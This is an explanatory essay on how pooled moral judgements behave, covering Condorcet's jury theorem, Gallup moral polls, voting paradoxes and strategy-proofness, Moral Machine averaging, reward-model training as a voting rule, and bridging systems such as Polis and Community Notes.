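Instability doesn't show that people are incompetent either. Someone whose settled view is right, but who reverses it by chance 7.6% of the time, is still right 92% of the time. If everyone were like that, the majority in a large group would almost never be wrong. The theorem fails when most people's settled views are wrong, which can happen even if nobody wavers.

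Independence is just as hard to secure. People in one country have often had the same schooling, heard the same sermons and watched the same television. If their upbringing gave them a prejudice, polling more of them will not cancel it out. Agreement among fewer people from different traditions would be better evidence, because they would have fewer sources of error in common.

Under the theorem, a small group of especially competent people can be more reliable than a larger group, because adding less competent voters can make a group worse. But a society that wanted to put moral questions to such a group would first have to identify the competent people. Professional training is not an obvious qualification, since the order of the boxcar cases affected philosophers no less than other academics. The philosopher David Estlund also argues that people excluded from a decision can reasonably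 object to being ruled by others whose superior competence isn't established beyond reasonable doubt.

### Majorities that were wrong together

The obvious objection to trusting majorities is that they have supported things we now think terrible. Large parts of many societies once accepted slavery, the subordination of women and the imprisonment of gay men. People's errors on these questions were connected, so they did not cancel out.

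Recent polls support a version of this objection that doesn't depend on who was right. In March 1996, 68% of Americans said that the law should not recognise same-sex marriages as valid, and in May 2022, 71% said that it should (Gallup, 2026). If the question has one correct answer that was the same in both years, a large majority was wrong in one of them. Yet the majority of only 100,000 independent voters, each with a competence of 0.51, would practically never be wrong, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed.

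The share of correct answers in a large group settles near *p*, so the polls suggest how low *p* was. If the later majority was right, only 27% of people gave the correct answer in 1996. In that case, on Condorcet's assumptions, a referendum that year would almost certainly have reached the wrong answer, and a higher turnout would have made the error even more likely.

One reply is that many historical majorities excluded the people most affected. Enslaved people had no vote on slavery, and their judgements might have changed the result. This is a good reply where the victims were numerous, but not for Gallup's 1996 poll, which included adults of every kind, because gay people were a small minority.

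A defender of majorities can also say that people in 1996 had worse evidence. Fewer of them knew openly gay couples, and nobody had seen what happens when a country lets them marry. Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem allows for this, because it says a group can do no better than its evidence and influences allow. But the realist then loses most of what they hoped for, because a big majority would show where the common evidence of the time pointed, and we would need another reason to think it pointed the right way.

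Another reply is that critics select the cases where majorities were wrong. Majorities have also condemned murder, theft and cruelty to children for centuries, and nobody lists these as successes because nobody disputes them. A handful of scandals can't establish how often majorities err. However, people rarely vote on whether murder is wrong, and majorities' record on clear cases may be weak evidence of how reliable they are on disputed ones.

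Critics who cite history rely on present opinion to decide which past majorities were mistaken, and future generations may think we are mistaken too. This makes any particular example less certain, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection to the theorem, because if present opinion is unreliable, today's majority is another example of a majority that got it wrong.

Given these replies, the realist can conclude only that counting more people is worthwhile because it removes mistakes peculiar to individuals, though it does not protect against mistakes shared across an era.

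### A quarter of a century of moral opinion

Every May since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans whether various behaviours are morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of the law. Some totals have hardly changed. According to Gallup's review of the series, 7% of Americans found extramarital affairs acceptable in 2001 and 8% did in 2025, and the figures for cloning humans were the same. Views on fur clothing were also similar in both years.

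Views on other issues have changed a lot. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose by 31 points in 21 years, and acceptance of polygamy rose from 7% to 21% between 2001 and 2025. Acceptance of medical testing on animals fell from almost two-thirds to slightly under half. Acceptance of the death penalty has also fallen, from a high of 71% in 2006, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026).

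| Morally acceptable | First result | Highest | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 64% | 62% |
| Death penalty | 63% (2001) | 71% (2006) | 56% | 52% |
| Gambling | 63% (2001) | 71% (2020, 2022) | 63% | 57% |
| Sex between teenagers | 32% (2013) | 46% (2022) | 41% | 35% |
| Changing one's gender | 46% (2021) | 46% (2021) | 40% | 38% |

The General Social Survey, which has interviewed Americans since 1972, shows the same contrast over a longer period. The share calling extramarital sex "always wrong" has stayed at roughly 70 to 80%, but support for same-sex marriage rose from about 11% in 1988 to 68% in 2018.

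Page and Shapiro's description fits many moral questions, but a total can also shift enough within one working life to turn a minority into a two-thirds majority. Chance reversals can't explain such shifts, because they would keep the total near one half or leave it where it was, but these totals crossed one half and kept rising.

A long series of polls can also have the wrong level and still show the right trend. In May 2004, Gallup found 42% support for recognising same-sex marriages in a poll that had first asked other questions about gay rights. In March and July that year, polls without those questions found 33% and 32%. The wording also differed a little, so the earlier questions may not account for the whole gap. Gallup's later figures come from polls that include the earlier questions, and if those questions raise reported support every time, the graph will look as smooth as it would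 without them.

Year-to-year changes are harder to interpret. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours fell by 6 to 9 points between May 2025 and May 2026. Birth control dropped from 90% to 83%, and having a baby outside marriage from 67% to 58%. Gallup describes all five falls as significant. About 750 people answered each question in 2026, with a margin of error of 5 points. If the margin was the same in 2025, the difference between the years has a margin of about 7 points. The 9-point fall for having a baby outside marriage is therefore unlikely to be chance. The 7-point fall for birth control is also unlikely to be chance, because margins narrow when nearly everybody agrees. The 6-point falls for gambling and for sex between teenagers are less certain.

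The five falls were also all measured in the same sample of 1,001 adults, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If that sample included too many people with traditional views, several totals would have dropped together, and Gallup's weighting by age, education and party might not have corrected for that. The 2027 poll should help to show whether opinion changed or the sample was unusual.

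A total can stay steady even when opinion within subgroups changes a lot. Acceptance of divorce fell only one point in a year, from 75% to 74%, while it dropped 14 points among independents and rose 12 among Republicans. Some of this may be error in small subsamples, and some people may have changed which party they identify with, but the two shifts largely offset each other in the national figure.

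On some questions, even the aggregate result changes sharply from year to year. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who thought the country's moral values were getting worse was 81% in 2024, 66% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. Chance alone doesn't produce swings of 14 or 15 points in samples of a thousand. When asked about the state of the country, people tend to react to the same recent events, so their reactions are unlikely to cancel out.

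### New people or changed minds

A country's moral opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people replace them. If a share *r* of the adult population is replaced each year, and the newcomers are *d* points more accepting than those they replace, overall acceptance rises by *r* × *d* points a year.

In Gallup's 2026 poll, 81% of adults under 35 found gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, compared with 48% of those aged 55 and over, a gap of 33 points. If 1.5% of adults were replaced by younger ones each year and the gap was about this wide throughout, replacement would have added half a point a year, or about 10 points between 2001 and 2022. Acceptance rose by 31 points over that period. This rough calculation suggests that most of the rise came from people who changed their answers. Dawn Baunach reached a similar conclusion from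 the General Social Survey in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012).

Acceptance averaged 70% in 2021 and 2022 and 63.5% over the next four years. Replacement is even less likely to explain this decline, because it was still pushing the total up. Unless the samples have changed, more people must have moved away from acceptance than the total shows.

On most questions, though, lasting changes of mind seem to be uncommon. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey data from people interviewed three times, two years apart. As in the third round of the dilemma study, the second answer would predict the third better than the first does if people had lastingly changed their minds, but not if their answers varied randomly around a settled view.

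Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, Kiley and Vaisey's results fitted settled views better overall than lasting change. Most of the changes they saw were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. This helps reconcile their findings with the rapid rise in acceptance of gay relations, which was a very prominent issue.

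A slow change of mind is also easy to miss in interviews a few years apart. If 2% of people permanently adopt a new view between two rounds, while 14% of answers differ by chance, the lasting changes will be hard to pick out. Yet if another 2% adopted the same view every two years, the total would move by 20 points in two decades. Lasting changes that are hard to detect in individuals can still make up most of a national trend, because the chance changes cancel out in the total while the lasting ones add up.

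### Which moral positions gain ground

Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova and colleagues (2019), in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*, tried to explain why opinion moves much faster on some moral issues than on others. They start from the observation that liberals and conservatives both respond to arguments about harm and fairness, while arguments from loyalty, authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. A position with better arguments from harm and fairness than its opposite can therefore win converts on both sides, while one that depends on purity can win them mainly among conservatives.

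This gives testable predictions. Strimling and colleagues measured how strongly people connected each position with each type of argument, then compared the results with 44 years of answers to the General Social Survey. Positions with the advantage in harm and fairness arguments were more popular among liberals to begin with. They also gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and did so faster when their advantage was larger.

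Several of Gallup's trends fit this pattern. Acceptance of gay relations grew quickly; it is easy to defend on grounds of fairness, and it is hard to show that such relations harm anyone. Acceptance of animal testing, which obviously harms animals, fell. Hardly anyone has come to accept extramarital affairs, which hurt the deceived spouse.

The declines since 2022 fit this explanation less well, because acceptance is 9 points below its peak even though the arguments about harm and fairness to gay people have not obviously changed. Strimling and colleagues describe a long-run tendency, and a few years of decline could be a pause, as Gallup allows. If acceptance kept falling for another decade, it would be hard to claim that the arguments alone drive the trend.

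The theory suggests that moral opinion follows arguments that people of different outlooks recognise, and doesn't simply drift. A realist might take this as good news. But the study measured which arguments persuade people, so a conservative who thinks loyalty or purity matters morally could accept all its results and still conclude that the public has been moving steadily in the wrong direction.

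## How the voting rule shapes the result and rewards strategic answers

Gallup asks about one behaviour at a time and offers two answers, so the answer with more support wins under almost any sensible rule. With three or more options, the result can depend on the voting rule. Suppose 100 people rank three policies on assisted dying: keeping the ban, a limited law for people who are dying, and a wide law for anyone who suffers unbearably.

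| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ban | Limited law | Wide law |
| 25 | Limited law | Wide law | Ban |
| 35 | Wide law | Limited law | Ban |

Three reasonable voting rules can produce three different winners from the same honest answers. If the option with the most first choices wins, the ban wins with 40. If the top two go to a runoff, the limited law drops out, its 25 supporters move to the wide law, and the wide law beats the ban by 60 to 40. If people compare the options two at a time, the limited law wins, beating the ban by 60 to 40 and the wide law by 65 to 35.

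Condorcet thought that an option that beats each of the others in a two-way vote should win. This principle is attractive, but he also discovered that sometimes no such option exists.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose instead that the public divides into three equal groups. The first prefers the ban, then the limited law, then the wide law. The second prefers the limited law, then the wide law, then the ban. The third prefers the wide law, but ranks the ban second and the limited law last because it thinks a law for the dying alone would imply that their lives matter less.

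The first and third groups prefer the ban to the limited law. The first and second prefer the limited law to the wide law. The second and third prefer the wide law to the ban. Each majority is two thirds, which would count as a consensus by one common standard, yet every option loses to one of the others. If three pollsters each asked about a different pair, all three could publish accurate results, but a government could not follow all of them.

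A parliament that votes on two options at a time will still reach a decision, but the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If members first vote between the ban and the limited law, the ban wins and then loses to the wide law. If they first vote between the two laws, the limited law wins and then loses to the ban. Whichever option is left out of the first vote wins the second, so a chair who knows how members will vote can decide the outcome by setting the order.

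Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. He set out conditions that such a rule might reasonably have to meet:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings, and always ranks all the options without a cycle.
- If everybody ranks one option above another, so does the group.
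- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever everyone else thinks.

No rule for a finite group meets all of them. Majority voting on pairs breaks the first condition because it can produce a cycle. Most other familiar rules break the third. In the 100-person example, the ban wins on first choices when all three options are on the ballot. If the wide law were removed, its 35 supporters would back the limited law, which would then beat the ban by 60 to 40. Nobody's view of the limited law or the ban would have changed. A pollster can therefore change which of two policies comes out ahead by adding a third.

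### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

Majorities can also contradict themselves on logically connected questions, even when each question has only two answers. Suppose a committee of three agrees that the law should allow assisted dying if and only if two things are true: dying people have a right to choose when to die, and safeguards can protect patients from pressure.

| | Is there a right to choose? | Can safeguards work? | Should the law allow it? |
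|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no rule can accept every combination of consistent judgements, give everyone an equal say, settle each question in the same way from the answers to that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of results.

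The committee could vote on the two premises and accept whatever follows, which would allow assisted dying. It would then have a coherent public justification for a law that two of its three members oppose. It could instead vote only on the conclusion and keep the ban, but it couldn't justify the ban with reasons that a majority shares, because most members accept a right to choose and most accept the safeguards. The same pattern can mislead people who read polls. If most people endorse each argument for a policy but most oppose the policy, a commentator may conclude that the public is confused, even though each person's view may be coherent.

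If the committee votes on the premises, Ben has a reason to lie. He accepts the first premise, that dying people have a right to choose, but he wants the ban to stay. If he votes against that premise, he and Carol outvote Anna, and the ban stays.

### When a false answer pays

The temptation to misstate one's view is very hard to remove. A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by doing so. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that when at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules that always pick a single winner without using chance are dictatorships, in which one person's favourite always wins.

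The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, shows how a misreport works. Suppose five members of a hospital committee rank four patients who need the same kidney. Each member gives three points to their first choice, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last. Three members rank the patients A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Patient A wins with 13 points to B's 12.

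If one of B's supporters put A last instead of second, A's total would fall to 11 and B would win with 12. If the other four members also put their favourite's main rival last, moving C and D up, C would win with 10 points to A's 9, even though all five members think that both A and B have a better claim than C.

Borda is supposed to have replied to this criticism that he meant his scheme only for honest people. But even a conscientious supporter of B might be tempted to vote strategically here, if they sincerely believe that giving the kidney to A would be wrong.

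### Why the median resists exaggeration

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but their actual rankings are often more restricted. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur if the options lie along one line and everyone prefers options nearer their own favourite to options further away on the same side. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*.

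Suppose five people disagree about how close to death a patient must be to qualify for assistance. Their preferred limits are 0 months (nobody qualifies), 3, 6, 12 and 24. The median, or middle answer, is 6 months. In a two-way vote, it beats any shorter limit because the people who want 6, 12 and 24 prefer it, and any longer limit because those who want 0, 3 and 6 do.

Taking the median of people's stated favourites is also strategy-proof, a result that Hervé Moulin developed into a general account of such rules in 1980. The person who wants 12 months gains nothing by asking for 60, because the middle answer is still 6, and asking for less than 6 would move the limit even further from 12. The person who wants 6 already gets it, so they have no reason to give a different answer.

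Averaging does not protect against strategic answers in this way. The average of the five answers is 9 months, and the person who wants 12 can raise it to 12 by answering 27. The person who wants 24 could then raise it to 24 by answering 84. The two people who want shorter limits can move the average much less, because neither can answer below zero.

A fixed scale limits how far one person can move a survey's average by exaggerating. In a survey of 1,000 people on a seven-point scale, someone who answers 7 when they mean 5 raises the average by only 0.002. If a campaign persuades 300 people to do this, the average rises by 0.6, but the median doesn't move if it was already below 5.

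The 100 people in the first example fit on a line from the ban to the wide law, and the limited law is the median. The second example had a cycle because the third group ranked the middle option last, so its preferences had two peaks. Some theorists hope that discussion before a vote can bring people's views closer to a single line.

The median also has drawbacks. If 51% of people want nobody to qualify, the median limit is zero, however strongly the other 49% feel. Many moral disagreements also involve more than one question, such as how ill a patient must be and whether the doctor may administer the drug. Taking the median on each question separately still prevents one person from gaining by lying, but no longer prevents a group from gaining by lying together.

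### Averaging a population's moral preferences

Researchers who wanted to teach machines a population's morality chose averaging. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that one of the Moral Machine's creators said the game was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. But several of the creators co-wrote *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which used 18 million choices by 1.3 million players to build a system that makes ethical decisions.

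For each player, the researchers estimated a weight for each of 23 features of an accident, such as the number of children at risk or whether the pedestrians were crossing illegally. They then averaged the players' weights. In an unavoidable accident, a car would use the averaged weights to score each possible outcome and choose the highest-scoring one. The researchers averaged in advance because a car has a fraction of a second to decide and can't run 1.3 million separate models in that time.

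Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once the car has this averaged model, the Borda count and most other common voting rules would all pick the same outcome. This makes the voting rule seem less important than it is, because the averaging has already determined how to trade one person's values against another's, and a different way of summarising the players could lead to different decisions.

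Noothigattu and colleagues also tested the shortcut against a Borda count over a sample of individual players' models. The averaged model chose the same outcome in 98% of cases with two options and 95% of cases with ten, but the test couldn't show whether the players would have accepted the decisions. The individual models were also rough, because the average player had made only about 14 choices. The researchers acknowledged this and presented the system as a proof of concept. They expected much of the noise to cancel out, but that would not remove any errors the players shared.

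Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how this kind of averaging affects a minority. In their model, everyone in the majority shares one set of weights and everyone in the minority shares another. We can picture each set as an arrow of fixed length whose direction represents how much each feature matters relative to the others. If the two options in a pair are equally likely to differ in any direction, the groups disagree about a share φ/180° of pairs, where φ is the angle between their arrows.

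The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority wins a dispute when the averaged arrow favours its side. If α is the minority's share of the population, then, with angles in degrees,

minority's share of disputes won = arctan[α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)] / φ.

The fraction's numerator is the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's. With a minority of 30% and an angle of 90°, it is arctan(0.3/0.7), or about 23°, so the minority wins 23/90, or 26%, of disputes. Other angles give these results:

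| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority makes up 30% of the group but always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and its share of wins falls as the disagreement grows. Feffer and colleagues consider this unfair. But the minority would win no disputes at all if people voted on each pair separately, or if the designer took the median weight for each feature. Someone who thinks majorities should prevail could complain that averaging gives the minority too much. As long as everyone answers honestly, averaging is a compromise, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is generous to the minority.

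The compromise can collapse when people answer strategically. In the 90° case, the majority can report weights that point about 25° further away from the minority's than its true weights do. This exactly cancels the minority's influence, so the average points where the majority wants it. The minority then can't do better than answering honestly, and it wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two sides reach a stable outcome, in which neither gains by changing its answer. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed, no stable outcome exists.

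These results depend on people knowing a lot. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't have to coordinate, but each must know how large the groups are and which direction the average points in. People in their model also report their weights directly, whereas Moral Machine players only clicked on pictures and had no way of knowing how other people's weights would affect the average. The model is therefore better evidence about what might happen if a published scheme controlled real cars than about how those players behaved.

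A designer can avoid both problems by picking one person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody then gains by lying, and a 30% minority gets its way 30% of the time on average. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't exclude this rule, because the theorem covers only rules that don't use chance. The obvious objection is that the rule leaves serious moral decisions to a lottery and ignores everyone except the person picked.

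### Training on human comparisons as a vote

Companies that train language models also combine many people's judgements, although they rarely describe this as voting. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

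Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the model's scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. The rankings match because training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate against the other answers equals its actual win rate, so an answer that wins more often must end up with a higher score.

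For example, suppose a chatbot can argue for assisted dying, argue against it or give a balanced account. 51% of people rank the argument for first, the balanced account second and the argument against third. The other 49% rank the balanced account first, the argument against second and the argument for third. Since 49% of people prefer the balanced account to the argument for, and everyone prefers it to the argument against, its average win rate is 74.5%. The argument for has an average win rate of 51%, because 51% of people prefer it to each of the others. The training would therefore favour the balanced account, although a majority prefers the argument for assisted dying.

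This may be a good result, because hardly anybody strongly objects to the balanced account. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, but note the standard complaint that it rewards blandness. The result also depends on which answers are compared. If the argument against, which is nobody's first choice, were removed, the argument in favour would beat the balanced account by 51% to 49%. Adding several near-copies of one answer can also change the scores, and language models constantly produce near-copies.

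A small technical decision can change the voting rule. Many developers first record only which answer the majority preferred in each pair, and discard the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many two-way contests they win. The argument for assisted dying wins both of its contests by 51% to 49%, so it would come first under that rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that training methods act as particular voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral.

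Real training only approximates these rules, because data is limited and reward models can't give every answer an independent score. Whether it rewards strategic answers also depends on the simplifying assumptions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training. They prove that training on pooled comparisons then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as answering each question by consulting a randomly chosen participant. If participants also always pick the answer they prefer, nobody gains by lying.

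That last condition is hard to meet. The kidney studies showed that people facing a close call often go against their usual choice. A strategic participant could pick the same side every time, even when the two answers seem almost equally good, and so count for more than an honest participant who wavers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is much less reassuring about training with limited data. It proves that existing methods are not strategy-proof and that a single strategic participant can make the trained model almost arbitrarily worse. This doesn't contradict Wojtowicz and colleagues, who set aside the problem of estimating people's preferences. In practice, a reward model has to generalise from a small sample of comparisons, so a few false answers can change its scores for many questions that nobody was asked. The 2025 paper also finds that, without further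 assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to lie must fall short of the best possible result.

Consulting a random participant also has a drawback even when everyone is honest. If a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, the rule usually follows the mild preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of total welfare has no upper limit in the worst case. When they tested the rule on real choices about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and Moral Machine accidents, however, it lost only a limited part of the best achievable total. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, some still ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random. A designer can limit how much anyone may lose, but this lowers average welfare somewhat and gives people a reason to exaggerate how much a decision harms them.

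### How often people answer strategically

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that people can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences, but they didn't show that people often notice or use these opportunities. To benefit, a person needs a good idea of how others will answer and a chance of changing the result. In *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013), Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe estimated that 63% to 85% of voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, meaning that they considered whether their vote could matter. Only 1.4% to 4.2% of those voters chose a candidate other than their favourite, because for most people the favourite was also the sensible strategic choice.

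A respondent in a national poll has even less to gain, since one answer in a thousand hardly moves a result that binds nobody. But lying in a poll carries no penalty, and pollsters can rarely distinguish someone who marks "strongly oppose" to send a message from someone who is strongly opposed. The incentive to lie is greatest in small committees whose members know one another's views, and in campaigns that can tell thousands of supporters how to answer. Either condition could apply to people who compare answers for an AI company, since there may be few of them and an employer or a campaign could tell them how to answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the choices in their experiments on real choices are honest, so the experiments can't show how common lying is.

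### What the impossibility theorems do not show

Some writers draw very broad conclusions from the theorems. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that no single policy can align a language model with the morality of every group. This is obviously true if one group permits only an act that another forbids, and proving it doesn't require Arrow's theorem. They also cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to support a claim that an algorithm which maximises social welfare will choose each group's favourite action equally often. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it is about when people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

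Arrow proved that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but those combinations may not occur in practice, and some rules may fail less often than others. A population whose views lie along one line has a clear majority winner, and a population with mixed views may have one too. A cycle does not show that people have no real moral opinions, since every person in the example had a definite ranking.

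His theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings and ignore how strongly people feel. A rule that adds up the strength of people's preferences can avoid the impossibility if one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. But people then have to report how strongly they feel, and they can exaggerate.

Votes between two options avoid these problems more easily, because majority rule can't produce a cycle and nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. Most moral polls, and all three Commons votes on assisted dying, took this form. But whoever chooses the two options can still determine the result. Of the 100 people in the first example, the same 60 would vote for either the limited law or the wide law over the ban, so whichever law is put to the vote will pass.

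## Procedures that look for agreement across opposed groups

Under majority rule, 60 people out of 100 can pass a law that the other 40 think deeply wrong. Some newer procedures instead favor proposals supported by groups that usually disagree, an approach designers call *bridging*. A proposal supported mainly by one side gets a low score, however large that side is.

Polis, an open-source program for online consultations, is an early example. The organiser posts short statements, and participants answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass" to each. They can also add statements for others to vote on. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) traces the program to 2012 and lists uses by governments in Taiwan, Finland and several other countries.

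Polis doesn't need to know anyone's party or religion. The software compares people's votes, puts those who vote alike into the same group, and scores each statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates. Suppose it finds one group of 800 people and another of 200:

| | Agree in group of 800 | Agree in group of 200 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
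| Second statement | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second scores twice as high. The score is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, would both agree. (Polis also makes a small correction for groups with few votes, which barely changes the scores here.) *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the aim as finding opinions that people both inside and outside any given group are likely to approve of.

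The rule gives each group equal weight, so individual votes can carry different weights. One more supporter in the small group would raise the first statement's score by 0.9/200, or 0.0045. One more in the large group would raise it by 0.2/800, or 0.00025, which is one-eighteenth as much. Someone who thinks every person's judgement should count equally will object, and the obvious reply is that equal votes would let the 800 people in the large group decide everything.

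### How Polis finds its groups

Polis starts from a table of votes, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most people don't vote on every statement, so it fills each gap with the statement's average vote. It then uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people differ most, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. Finally, it groups people who are close together on the map into clusters.

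Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions two of these steps. Principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and a standard clustering method may not suit a program meant to help people deliberate.

Gelauff examined 119 Polis consultations, with a median of 332 participants. Polis always divides participants into two to five groups, even if they hardly disagree. It also updates the previous grouping as votes arrive, so the result depends partly on the order of events. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 consultations, usually increasing. He claims only that his groupings are different, not that they are better.

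When a statement's score is the product of its support in each group, the number of groups can change which statement wins. Suppose one statement has 90% support in the large group and 40% in the small one, and another has 65% and 60%. The second wins, by 0.39 to 0.36. If the software then splits the large group into two halves with identical views, the first statement wins without any change in votes, by 0.32 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4) to 0.25 (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.6).

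This matters less if people use Polis only to explore a disagreement. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says on its *Opinion Groups* page that the groups help participants see where they stand, understand people who think differently and find common ground. A rough map may be good enough for that, but it is harder to defend when the scores decide which statements become rules.

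A social-choice method may also make people feel better represented than Polis does. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), with a nationally representative sample, in which people felt better represented by the social-choice method's summary.

### Community Notes

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes, which began in 2021 on Twitter, now X. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Most notes concern facts, so the results may not carry over to moral questions, but the system shows how a bridging rule works when more than a million people have used it.

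Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper partly by X staff, give the model at the centre of the system. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 is "helpful", 0.5 is "somewhat helpful" and 0 is "not helpful":

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the user's position on a scale of viewpoints by the note's position on the same scale, *f*ₙ. It is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The computer chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. X publishes the note if *i*ₙ is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that *f*ₙ must be between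 −0.5 and 0.5.

A simplified example, without the penalty or differences in generosity, shows how this discounts one-sided support. Suppose μ is 0.2 and users belong to two camps, at +0.5 and −0.5. If 900 people in the first camp call a note helpful and 100 in the second call it unhelpful, the values that fit are *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 1, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden despite 90% approval. If 70% of each camp call a note helpful and the rest call it unhelpful, *i*ₙ = 0.5 and *f*ₙ = 0, so X publishes it.

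In this simplified case, *i*ₙ is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.2, so strong support in one camp can make up for weak support in the other more than it can in Polis. With 100% approval in one camp and 30% in the other, *i*ₙ is 0.45, which is high enough, but *f*ₙ is 0.7, so the second condition blocks the note.

The model learns only one scale of viewpoints. If that scale mainly separates left from right, the model could treat a note as common ground even if it appeals to religious people in both parties and offends everyone else. Meta started with X's algorithm but, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), now combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus.

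### What the notes achieve

The notes seem to be accurate, at least on medicine. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. Bridging may also have made raters less polarised. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the system switched from majority voting to bridging, and finds less polarisation afterwards. But it measures polarisation by the algorithm's own estimates of where people and notes stand, and other things on the platform may have changed too.

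The drawback is that few notes ever appear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, using data up to June 2026, found that 9.4% of notes had "helpful" status, while 87.1% still needed more ratings. Notes can remain in the second group because too few people have rated them, as well as because raters disagree. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that a note needs about ten ratings in practice to become "helpful", and that 54% of the notes still waiting had fewer.

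Agreement also takes time. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median of 18.1 hours. The figures may differ because a few very late notes affect an average more than a median, and because the studies may cover different periods. Both delays are longer than the time a typical post takes to get half of its reposts, which is about six hours.

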